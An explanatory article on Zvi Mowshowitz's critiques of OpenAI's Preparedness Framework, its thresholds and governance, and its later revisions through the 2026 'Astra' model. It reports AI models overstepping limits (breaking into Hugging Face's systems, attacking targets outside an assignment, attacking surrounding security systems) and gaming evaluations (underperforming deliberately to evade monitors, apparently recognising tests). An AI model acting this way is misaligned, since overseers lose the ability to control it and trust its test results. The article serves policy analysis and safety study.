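# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and weak-to-strong generalization paper, December 2023

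## What did OpenAI publish in December 2023, and what did Mowshowitz think of it overall?

In December 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and GPT-4, published a research paper, a grants program and a policy, all meant to help keep more powerful AI systems safe. The policy was the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how OpenAI would measure catastrophic risks from its models and when it would hold a model back. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed all three within about a week. The paper underwhelmed him. He found the policy much better than he had expected, though he called it inadequate as it stood.

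Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, best known for its long weekly roundups of AI news. He takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, and the roundups have separate standing sections for people who worry about it and people who do not. He is enthusiastic about most other technology. *AI #43* (2023), his roundup for that week, opens with his delight at a new class of antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI.

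Mowshowitz reviews a document in order, quoting passages and responding to each, so praise and alarm can appear a few lines apart. Readers can always see which sentence he is objecting to, but it is harder to tell how much each objection affects his overall view. The best guide to that view is the list of eight takeaways that opens and closes his post on the framework.

### From the first scaling policies to the framework

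Policies like OpenAI's were about three months old. In September 2023 the AI testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, described a kind of policy it called a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered this as a first step companies could take by themselves, though METR expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to contain the risks. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had published the first such policy a few days earlier with METR's help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

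Before the AI Safety Summit that November, the British government asked the leading companies for their own policies. OpenAI's update for the summit listed the kinds of risk it planned to track and promised a spectrum of actions against them. Mowshowitz reviewed the companies' answers in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). He credited OpenAI with past caution, since it had spent more than six months evaluating and fine-tuning GPT-4 before release. But he thought its written policy committed the company to nothing, because it had no numbers and didn't specify which findings would lead to which actions.

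On 14 December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed that year to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, released its first paper. It tested whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also launched $10 million in grants for outside researchers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, a month after its board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Mowshowitz posted *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023) on the forum LessWrong on 21 December and covered the paper and the grants in his roundup the same week.

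### How the framework worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt only with catastrophic risk. The company defined this as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people, up to and including threats to human existence. It chose four categories to track:

- Cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to attack computer systems.
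- CBRN, meaning help with creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- Persuasion, meaning the power of a model's output to change what people believe or do.
- Model autonomy, meaning the ability to act without supervision, which includes copying itself, escaping the company's control and doing AI research.

Each category had four levels, from Low through Medium and High to Critical. Low meant that the danger was not yet a significant problem. In persuasion, for example, Critical meant that a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI reasoned that a model's abilities might not all grow at the same pace, so it graded the categories separately, and a rise in any one was enough to trigger its commitments.

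OpenAI planned to give every model two grades in each category. For the pre-mitigation grade, testers would try to get the most dangerous results they could from the model without safeguards, including by fine-tuning it (training it further) for the particular misuse they were testing. For the post-mitigation grade, they would repeat the tests with safeguards in place, such as trained refusals, access limited to trusted users, or the removal of dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI would use the pre-mitigation grade to decide how much security the model needed. Mowshowitz approved of grading every model this way, partly because somebody might steal the unprotected version and partly because it shows what competitors' models may soon be able to do.

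OpenAI said it would test models before, during and after training, and in particular after any major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computation that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms.

The results would go on a scorecard, which the company promised to update often. In December it published only a template with invented grades, and most of the test results behind them were written as "X%". Mowshowitz wanted to see the real scorecard. He gave his own guesses for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and used decimals because he thought a continuous scale would be more useful than four levels.

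| Category | OpenAI's invented example, before and after mitigation | Mowshowitz's guess for GPT-4 Turbo (1 is Low, 4 is Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low, Low | 2.1 |
| CBRN | Low, Low | 1.7, marked as uncertain |
| Persuasion | Medium, Low | 1.5 |
| Model autonomy | Medium, Low | 1.8 |
| Unknown unknowns | Low, Low | 2.2 |

The last row covers dangers nobody has yet thought to test for. Mowshowitz gave it his highest number and wrote elsewhere in the post that the most important risks were likely to be of this kind.

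Under the framework, OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or below in every category. It would develop a model further only if its post-mitigation grade was High or below, except for work that made the model safer. Once a model reached High before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to strengthen its defences against theft.

OpenAI illustrated each rule with a hypothetical case. In one, a newly trained model reaches High in persuasion. The company holds back the release, protects the model against thieves such as foreign disinformation groups, and adds safeguards until repeated tests put the model at Medium. In the other, staff discover a better prompting method and work out that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training until it has safeguards that keep the post-mitigation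 grade at High. Mowshowitz objected strongly to the second case because the model may still have Critical abilities underneath its safeguards.

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025 with a second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which has three tracked categories instead of four.

### The eight takeaways

Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed and that it was a beta, open to revision. He found it very vague in several places, but it exceeded his expectations and he "updated positively", meaning he thought better of OpenAI. He was glad that he and the company could now "talk price", though they were often far apart. The Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high to him, and he thought a mistake there could lose everything. He also thought the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. There was a long way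 to go, in his view, but he considered that expected.

"Talking price" comes from the old joke in which two people have agreed on the principle and are haggling over the amount. Here the principle is that some capabilities are too dangerous to release, or even to create, and that a company should say in advance which ones. Mowshowitz had used the same phrase about Anthropic in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, where he asked whether they were talking price yet and answered "Maybe". The beta framework defined levels and attached consequences to them, which was much of what he had found missing from OpenAI's summit statement. That probably explains much of his warmth. When he called the framework "better than expected", his expectations were low because he thought the earlier policy committed OpenAI to nothing.

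Like Mowshowitz, Zach Stein-Perlman found the framework vague. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, he pointed out that OpenAI spoke of adopting it immediately, although all of its evaluations were only illustrative and the scorecard had not launched. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative and its list of categories as almost certainly incomplete, and Mowshowitz gave the company credit for this candour. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had now both produced detailed documents with real and costly commitments, and that neither document was complete or adequate yet, but neither claimed to be.

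The caveat about good faith matters more than its place near the end of the list suggests. A company under commercial pressure can adjust a model until it passes a particular set of tests without making it much safer, a worry Mowshowitz repeated several times in the post. In his earlier piece, he said he was judging Anthropic's policy as if he did not trust Anthropic, because other companies might copy the text and because the people applying it would be under great strain. He allowed that a policy that works only when the company is trustworthy could still help, but thought that was a lot to assume. By that standard, OpenAI's framework was a promising draft but not much of a guarantee. When Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI's Preparedness team boasted that the company would "ship so hard on safety", he replied that he was not ready to call it that, though he called the framework a large move in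 the right direction, especially if OpenAI kept to its spirit.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's policy was the obvious comparison. OpenAI graded four dangers separately, while Anthropic placed each model as a whole on a single scale of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Mowshowitz had ranked Anthropic first among the companies that sent policies to the summit. He read Anthropic's other statements for the summit as diplomacy, but he thought its RSP was a real document whose wording was meant to count. He had also found that it left much to be filled in later, including the definition of the fourth level. He thought the conditions for holding back a release were meaningful, but he saw little that would make the company stop training.

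Mowshowitz preferred OpenAI's name, "Preparedness Framework", to "responsible scaling policy". He thought the latter was inaccurate because no company had shown him a policy for deciding which models to train that he considered close to responsible. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objecting that the phrase assumes scaling can be done responsibly and that a company should keep scaling by default. Mowshowitz had said he would accept "Conditional Pause Commitments", among other replacements. The Federation of American Scientists also found "Preparedness Framework" clearer. Mowshowitz thought the value of these policies depended largely on whether they made good regulation easier or harder to pass, and a name that includes "responsible" could help persuade a government that nothing more is needed.

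He also preferred OpenAI's testing schedule. Anthropic had committed to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI at every doubling. OpenAI would therefore test twice as often for the same growth in compute, leaving less room for a dangerous ability to appear between tests. Mowshowitz had been uneasy about Anthropic's interval because it assumes that abilities grow smoothly enough for a company to anticipate the next one. More frequent tests reduce that worry but don't remove it. He argued that a small team of testers can't find everything the whole internet will get a model to do after release, so the thresholds have to leave a margin for what the testers miss.

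Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone could copy to obtain it. OpenAI's cybersecurity category covered attacks that people might carry out with a model. The framework treated theft of the model itself separately, under a security requirement that began at High. Anthropic's stated goal for its third level was that criminals and other non-state groups would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. Mowshowitz considered even this insufficient because he expected a state to think the expense worth it. He still wanted at least that much emphasis from OpenAI immediately, and wrote that the best time to restrict access to the weights had been several years earlier. He thought OpenAI had the most to lose because it had the most capable models, and that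 a stolen GPT-5 would be bad for the company and in the long run for everyone, even if the model scored below High.

Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the third version its most significant update yet.

### A cooler welcome for the paper

In *AI #43*, Mowshowitz considered the framework the "more exciting" publication and an excellent start. He welcomed the paper but was highly sceptical of the path the Superalignment team was taking, both in the paper and in a follow-up post by Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders. He was encouraged that the team's ideas had become concrete enough for their flaws to show while there was time to adjust. He added that he could be wrong.

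His disagreements with the framework were mostly about where to draw lines, which OpenAI could change in the next version. He doubted that the paper's method would work at all for the systems that mattered most. He simply liked the grants. He thanked OpenAI for the money and for handing it out quickly, and said it was now Google and Anthropic's turn.

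## Did he think the danger levels and the rules attached to them were safe?

Mowshowitz mostly did not think the danger levels and their rules were safe. He was largely content for OpenAI to release a model that only just reached Medium, but he did not accept rules that let it release anything below High. In cybersecurity and autonomy, he thought a model would become too dangerous to keep training well before it met OpenAI's definition of Critical. He objected most strongly to the rule that let OpenAI keep developing a model with Critical abilities as long as safeguards brought its grade down to High.

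### The four scales

OpenAI defined the top two levels by what a model could do. A model reached a level by meeting any one of the conditions listed for it in the table, which condenses OpenAI's wording.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds valuable ways into well-defended systems and shows that they work, without human help; or carries out such an operation from a detailed strategy | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, without human help; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |
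| CBRN | Enables an expert to develop a new threat; or helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or helps anyone at all to create a known one; or runs the whole production process through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Produces content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Produces content that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
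| Model autonomy | Does open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives, makes a profit and copies itself in the wild with minimal instruction; or escapes current security; or does AI research entirely by itself |

Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity scale was better than the others, but that its High and Critical levels were too close together. A model that met both conditions for High would be almost at Critical, so a company might have little time to act between the two. He also imagined a GPT-5 that still needed repeated human help but let many people of ordinary skill carry out serious attacks for the first time. It would fall short of High, but he wasn't sure that releasing it would be responsible, since attackers would get it at the same time as defenders. He wanted OpenAI to change "all software projects" in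 the definition of Critical to a majority of them, or even a substantial percentage. He feared that a model that met the definition as written could take control of civilisation through its computers.

Mowshowitz called the CBRN scale a mess, though he didn't think it was obviously too strict or too lax. OpenAI treated a weak new threat as an early sign of a catastrophic one, but he guessed that a model that could produce the weak threat in a test could help a dedicated expert produce the catastrophic one. He also saw little difference between helping people who had taken an introductory course and helping anyone, because he thought a few billion people could get through the relevant material in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. Of the three Critical conditions, only the automated production process seemed to him clearly distinct from High.

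Gunn, a biologist with a doctorate, went further, calling the proposed CBRN evaluations nonsense and saying they seemed to have been written without any scientist's input. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had to address these criticisms and added more of his own, but he found the verdict a bit harsh. He thought Gunn was asking whether a laboratory could run the tests from the document as it stood, and he didn't believe OpenAI intended that yet. The sample tests support both of them. They compare people using a search engine and GPT with people using only the search engine, on accuracy, completeness and innovation, but they don't give the number of participants or the size of improvement that would move a model up a level.

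Mowshowitz marked persuasion "incomplete" and wanted OpenAI to say how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He also thought that tests of written argument would miss voice, images, months of contact, and cruder methods such as blackmail and bribery. In OpenAI's hypothetical scorecard, safeguards reduced a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. He pointed out that if they did this by making the model refuse political requests, it could still persuade people of everything else. He suggested testing with harmless goals, such as getting people to keep a gratitude journal, since a model that can do that can presumably also get them to buy branded thank-you cards. He thought no conversation with a model at the Critical level would be safe, because it might convince its testers that it was harmless.

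Autonomy alarmed him most. He called each of the three Critical conditions a "five-alarm fire" and wanted to weaken all of them substantially so that they would apply sooner. He would have halted development at High, at least until researchers knew far more about controlling such systems. OpenAI agreed with him about how dangerous these abilities were. In its notes on the thresholds, it wrote that a model able to copy itself or escape would be very difficult to control, and that one able to do AI research alone could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. They disagreed about how close to these abilities a company could safely go.

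He also considered adding one or two categories for general intelligence and economic value. A very useful model puts people under pressure to hand decisions over to it, even if it scores low on every specific danger.

### The case for decimals

Mowshowitz used decimal scores for GPT-4 Turbo in his argument about the rules. On a four-level scale, models at 2.0 and 2.9 both count as Medium, so OpenAI could release either. He could accept safeguards that brought a dangerous model down to a robust 2.0, but he feared that a company would stop at 2.9, just low enough to pass the tests.

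A finer scale would show that kind of near miss, but only if the tests could support it. Mowshowitz thought a number would help most for persuasion, which was also the category where OpenAI had the most work left in defining what to measure.

### Why he wanted the halt to come earlier

Mowshowitz answered the rule on further development with "No no no no no!" His argument runs roughly as follows.

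1. If a company lets a model reach Critical and then stops, it has created a Critical model. Such a model is dangerous to have around at all, even if nobody releases it.
2. Nobody knows that training and fine-tuning are themselves safe for a model that can break into any computer or persuade almost anyone of anything.
3. Safeguards added later can't protect anyone during that period. A company should therefore not count them towards the grade unless they operate continuously, including during training.
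4. The company must stop when further development could plausibly take the model to Critical, judged without its safeguards.

If a model crossed the line anyway, he wanted OpenAI to bring the model's underlying abilities back down to a robustly High level, with no substantial risk of crossing again before the next test. Failing that, he thought OpenAI should at least isolate the model and stop enhancing it. He suggested the policy might also require OpenAI to delete the model and alert the authorities.

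The framework partly addressed this by providing for a halt before the Critical threshold. The rule applied when OpenAI reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, and the company promised to have mitigations ready by the time the model got there. In the framework's second example, OpenAI stops training based on a forecast six months ahead. Mowshowitz praised the forecasting language wherever it appeared, but he wanted to know how OpenAI would make the forecasts.

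But in the same example, once OpenAI has shown that its mitigations keep the grade at High, it goes ahead with the development that takes the underlying model to Critical. The halt gives the company time to prepare for a Critical model, whereas Mowshowitz wanted it to avoid making one. He and OpenAI disagree about whether anyone can trust safeguards around a system with those abilities, and better forecasting would not settle that.

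OpenAI also said it would need dependable evidence that a Critical model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. Mowshowitz could imagine this for a model whose only Critical ability was in CBRN, since it might be safe if nobody provoked it. He found it much harder to believe for the other categories, and for persuasion he didn't see how such evidence could exist.

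A reader commenting under his post found it odd that a company would work so hard to bring out abilities it had vowed to remove, when it could instead build narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another agreed with nearly everything Mowshowitz had written and proposed that the American government send its experts to help AI companies isolate their computers from outside networks.

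### What version 2 changed

The second version of OpenAI's framework, in April 2025, removed much of what Mowshowitz had argued about. It dropped persuasion altogether and abolished the Low and Medium levels. The tracked categories became biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which it would study without the same commitments.

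The company also described the two remaining levels in new terms. According to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needed them during development too. OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

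In May 2025 Mowshowitz reread his first analysis, stood by essentially all of it, and judged the new version of the framework a step backwards on balance. He liked the clearer biological and chemical thresholds and accepted the demotion of nuclear and radiological threats, but he objected to the removal of persuasion. OpenAI thought that society as a whole should deal with many of the risks from persuasion. He replied that this made no sense for a model that could talk almost anyone into anything, because people under its influence wouldn't want to stop it. OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

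He was also sorry to lose the lower levels, which had let him place a model on a scale from harmless to catastrophic. He thought the new threshold for Critical self-improvement was far too high. A model could meet it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months. He calculated that several generations would pass before anyone confirmed the second condition.

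He called the new text on safeguards a large retreat but said it changed little in practice. The beta had not explained how OpenAI would get a High model down to Medium, so a hopeful reader could assume the company would remove the dangerous abilities. Version 2 made clear that OpenAI would leave those abilities in place and put protections around them.

### Astra, the first Critical model

The question became practical on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused only those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

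OpenAI also paused training for longer because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. It held back some larger runs for longer. These runs were meant to produce future versions of Astra using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

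News reports conflated these events. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was then still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for better security. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released Astra on 3 September.

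The pauses came before OpenAI judged that Astra had met the threshold, and the large run had resumed by the time OpenAI announced that judgement. But the August tests were finding abilities that Astra already had, which is the situation Mowshowitz had warned about in 2023. The framework's example involved six months' notice, whereas the warning about Astra came from a few days of tests on the model itself.

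OpenAI met some of Mowshowitz's demands. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's network access and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also held back the larger runs, which delayed the move from a possibly Critical model to a more capable one. But it kept training and testing Astra wherever the new controls were in place, and it released the model because it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Mowshowitz had asked for the underlying abilities to be reduced or for all further enhancement to stop. He had allowed in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted users might work for cybersecurity. OpenAI did this with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, giving them first to a small group of testers, but it released the model itself widely.

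The threshold had also moved towards the one he wanted. The beta had required attacks across all software projects, while the definition that OpenAI applied to Astra required them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The change may have mattered, because Astra would have had trouble meeting the old requirement, though it might still have qualified under the other Critical condition, which covers new strategies of attack. In OpenAI's tests, Astra used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-defended browser and to gain full control of a well-defended operating system. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target within the limits of its own tests.

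In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the Critical rating but doubted that the pauses would mean much. OpenAI had disclosed that it began training a new internal model on 28 August, the day it restarted the large run. Within eight days, thousands of agents running on the new model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. He argued that a pause of a few weeks achieves very little if a company can get a generation ahead that quickly.

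He also distrusted the evidence for the safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Mowshowitz would have found a moderate fall reassuring, but a fall to zero made him suspect that Astra knew when it would be caught. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought training might have covered up specific misbehaviour without changing its cause. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques developed long before the incident, and that the test was unlike anything in Astra's training.

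This is the old worry about a model at 2.9, except that the model might also work out what the tests are meant to detect. Some of the evidence supports Mowshowitz. OpenAI reported that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated exercises, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled this out more explicitly. Astra often remarked that the exercises might be simulations, so it is hard to know what it would do in a real system.

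### Rewriting the rules

By then OpenAI had decided the framework needed to change. On 18 August the company promised to "evolve" it to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models that were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release as separate stages. Treating research as a stage with its own dangers fits Mowshowitz's second premise, that training may be unsafe before anyone outside the company uses the model.

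At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. The check would come before the limit, as Mowshowitz had asked in 2023, but safeguards would still count as a reason to proceed. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

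OpenAI argues for shared limits on the grounds that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentioned the withdrawal when OpenAI announced its own slowdown six months later.

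## Who could stop a dangerous model, and did he think they would?

Under the beta framework, OpenAI's chief executive decided whether a risky model went ahead, and only the board of directors could overrule him. Mowshowitz was glad the board had this power but wasn't sure it would use it. He wanted four groups to have to agree before OpenAI took a serious risk. The board's power over the chief executive was a sensitive subject in December 2023, because the board had tried to remove him a month earlier and failed.

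### The board crisis of November 2023

A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its board answered to neither investors nor staff. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and explained almost nothing else. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, changed sides. Within five days the parties agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board.

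Mowshowitz collected the events around Sam Altman's firing in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023) and interpreted them in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023) as a fight over who controlled the company. That October, Helen Toner, a director, had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's signals of commitment to safety above OpenAI's. Altman rebuked her for it, and senior staff discussed whether she should leave the board. Mowshowitz thought Altman was using an obscure paper as a pretext, and that he would have reshaped the rest of the board once she was gone. The four directors who fired Altman did so because they had a majority for the moment.

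In *AI #43* he lost patience with a Foreign Affairs article that described the crisis as a clash over the effects of OpenAI's products on society, writing that this was "very much not what happened". But in his own account, safety was a large part of the background. He wrote that Toner, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley wanted a more cautious company than Altman did, and that Sutskever reportedly thought Altman was moving too fast. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel put more weight on these disagreements. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their reporting strongly supported the theory that disagreements about commercial speed and safety led to the firing. The two accounts are closer than Mowshowitz's reply suggests, since people who disagree about how fast to move will also fight over who gets to decide.

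The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Mowshowitz still thinks the conduct merited firing. His main charge, in *OpenAI #12*, is that Altman tried to force out a director by lying to board members about what other members had said.

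Mowshowitz's most relevant point for the framework was that the old board's only move against the chief executive was to fire him. Firing is so disruptive that a chief executive can bet the board won't dare. One reader found the lack of a middle option odd, because most bosses have choices between dismissing someone and letting them do as they like. A month after the crisis, OpenAI wrote a middle option into the framework.

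### How a decision was supposed to travel

OpenAI set out four steps:

1. The Preparedness team tests models, forecasts risks and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the leadership and the board.
2. The SAG, whose members come from across the company, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Its chair has the last word within the group.
3. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, decides.
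4. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

The detailed rules favoured the leadership. The leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair after consulting the board, and the membership changed every year. It could also make decisions without the SAG, and OpenAI stated this explicitly so that nobody would think the group could "filibuster". The SAG was supposed to treat a pause as a last resort. Changes to the framework went through the same steps, so the chief executive could approve a looser rule as well as a riskier model, unless the board objected.

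OpenAI did help the board by promising to send directors the documents automatically and letting them demand more. The company also promised outside audits and a safety drill at least once a year. But in both of its hypothetical cases, the SAG accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees and the board lets the decision stand. OpenAI gave no example of a disagreement, which is when the procedure would matter most.

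KION's headline was *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. Mowshowitz agreed in theory, since if one party decides and another can overrule it, the second is really deciding. In practice, he wanted to know how OpenAI would keep the board fully informed, whether the directors would feel able to use their override, and how they could defer to the leadership enough but not too much. Automatic reports partly solve the information problem, although the people writing them work for the chief executive. The reports don't make the directors more willing to overrule the leadership, and the new directors had just seen what happened to their predecessors.

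### Four vetoes and a red button

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the procedure treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way. He thought proceeding should be harder, and wanted to require all four groups to sign off on a potentially risky release or on developing a model past a checkpoint. Reasonable decisions would stay with the leadership, and people could disagree without resorting to a veto.

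He would also have given each group a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency until everyone had time to think. The beta framework had a fast track for urgent cases, but it only sped up the SAG's review, and the chair still had to work with the leadership on any immediate response. Mowshowitz also wanted some people from outside OpenAI on the SAG.

His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He wrote that the engineers could advise but not veto, and that the people deciding were under political pressure. The full history fits his argument a little less well. The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, and the company at first recommended against launching in the cold. After NASA pushed back, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.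 The company had something close to a veto and gave it up under pressure from its customer. A veto held by the engineers themselves might have saved the shuttle, if they could have withstood the same pressure.

Giving more people a veto could stop more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Mowshowitz's, that one person wrongly passes a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 5% of the time. If four such people judge independently and each has a veto, a dangerous model gets through only if all four wrongly pass it, which happens about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). A safe model also needs all four to pass it, so they block 18.5% of safe models (1 − 0.95⁴).

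The gain shrinks if one person appoints the others. Suppose the other three follow the chief executive half the time and judge for themselves the other half. The chance of passing a dangerous model is then 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027), or 15.4%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 30% | 5% |
| Four independent vetoes | 0.8% | 18.5% |
| Four vetoes, three holders following the chief executive half the time | 15.4% | 11.8% |

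A dangerous model is nineteen times as likely to get through in the last row as in the row above it. Even people who never defer to each other may miss the same danger if they all rely on the same tests. If the Preparedness team misses it, the SAG and the board probably will too. That is a good argument for Mowshowitz's outside members, provided they bring their own evidence.

One argument for leaving the decision with the leadership is that blocking 18.5% of safe models would lose the company money and keep useful tools from people, including those who defend computer systems. The company may also fall behind less careful rivals. When one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas four signatories may each count on the others to catch a mistake. The leadership can also act quickly, and the rule against filibusters lets it halt a model without waiting for a committee. People with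 vetoes also sometimes use them to bargain in unrelated disputes.

But blocking a safe model is a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous one, because a company can reconsider a block but may be unable to undo a catastrophe. If one model in twenty were dangerous, the four independent vetoes would block about nine extra safe models for each extra dangerous one they stopped. Mowshowitz thought that a mistake at the highest risk level could lose everything, so he would presumably accept that tradeoff.

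Under his proposal, a release would also stop if the board did nothing, because it would need the board's signature, whereas under the beta a decision stood unless the board acted. I think his design is better for directors who may be reluctant to confront a chief executive, though it helps much less if the chief executive has chosen them.

### What happened to the safeguards

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of the framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressed to finish their tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited people to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A Preparedness team with a veto could have asked more forcefully for a second week.

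That same month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of its board. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. The second version of the framework, two months later, kept the same basic arrangement. OpenAI described the SAG as an internal group of company leaders whose recommendations the leadership "can approve or reject", and said the board's committee oversees those decisions.

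Mowshowitz still wanted several veto points, ideally four. In May 2025 he called version 2 of the framework a "trust us" document, because the leadership could make any decision it liked and could also rewrite the framework. The SAG could consult independent experts but didn't have to. He concluded that the decision was Altman's, "Full stop." The board could technically reverse it or fire him, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the last attempt to remove Altman had failed, even with directors Altman had not picked. He gave OpenAI credit for not pretending to bind itself. He had no confidence that anyone in the leadership would listen if the safety staff raised the alarm.

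The "full stop" has needed a qualification since OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general announced that the Safety and Security Committee would have the power to require safeguards, or even halt a release, when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This is the closest OpenAI has come to the veto Mowshowitz wanted. But the committee has to step in to use this power, as with the beta's override, so it depends on directors who are well informed and willing to act.

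The start of the chain has changed too. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody disputed the division of the work. The argument is mostly about whether the result still counts as a team. It matters more to the framework whether someone still considers the separate risks together and can press the combined case on the leadership. Jain could do that, but much would then depend on one executive.

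OpenAI wrote "we are releasing" when it announced Astra, its first model at the Critical level, in September 2026. Under version 2 of the framework, the leadership had the authority to make that decision, on the SAG's recommendation and with oversight from the board's committee.

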